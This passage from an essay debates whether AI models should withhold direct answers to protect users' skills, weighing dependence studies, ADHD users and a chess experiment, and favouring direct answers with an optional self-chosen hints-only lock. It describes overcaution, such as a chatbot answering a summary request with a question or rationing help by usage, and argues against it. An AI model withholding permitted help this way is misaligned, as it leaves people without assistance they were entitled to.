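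The accounts show that people worry about this, but not that their abilities have declined. The argument still has some force, because a student benefits from an easy answer today but the harm comes months later, when it is hard to connect the two. The chess experiment also shows that even people who see the problem clearly may want help resisting the urge to press the button.

The opposing argument is that withholding an answer for the user's own good treats an adult like a pupil. Nobody expects a manager who hires an accountant to prove that she can still do the books. The objection is stronger for disabled people, because they often deal with others who think they know best. Zhang and colleagues complain that existing systems often treat adults with ADHD as passive subjects of diagnosis and do not give them control over how they communicate. A chatbot that answers a request for a summary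 with "What do you think the main point is?" would repeat this mistake with someone who asked because they cannot keep the main point in mind.

If an assistant withholds help, the woman with the benefits form might give up and lose the money. The assistant can't easily make an exception for her without information about her memory problems, and she should not have to disclose a medical condition to get a direct answer.

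Milton and colleagues warn against treating heavy use as an illness. Many questionnaires on AI dependence borrow from addiction research. Yet on such measures, the 74 participants who said they felt dependent did not score as dependent. They used chatbots more than the other participants, but were also more likely to say they did so to improve their abilities. An assistant that rationed help according to how often someone used it would therefore restrict some people trying to learn.

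The two sides often have different people in mind. The case for protecting users from over-reliance is strongest for a teenager who is still learning a skill, and schools already decide when pupils may use a calculator. It is weakest for an adult who has chosen to rely on a tool, understands what that involves and would struggle without it. For adults in general, answering directly seems the better default, because a learner can easily ask for hints instead, while a person who needs direct help may have to argue for it every time if hints are the default.

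This default applies to protecting skills and does not excuse developers for hiding mistakes. Someone who relies on a chatbot for drug information has not freely accepted the risk if the chatbot sounds equally sure of everything. Showing a source or honestly expressing doubt does not reduce the help they get, and it also helps people who can't do the task themselves and never will.

A developer could offer an optional lock for people who want protection from their own habits. A student could choose to get only hints until the end of term, and any change to that setting would take a day to come into effect. This would restrict students more than study mode does, but they would have chosen it. Many of the 40% of chess students who said they would rather train without tips might have used such a lock. The woman with the benefits form would still get full help because she would never have to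 turn it on.
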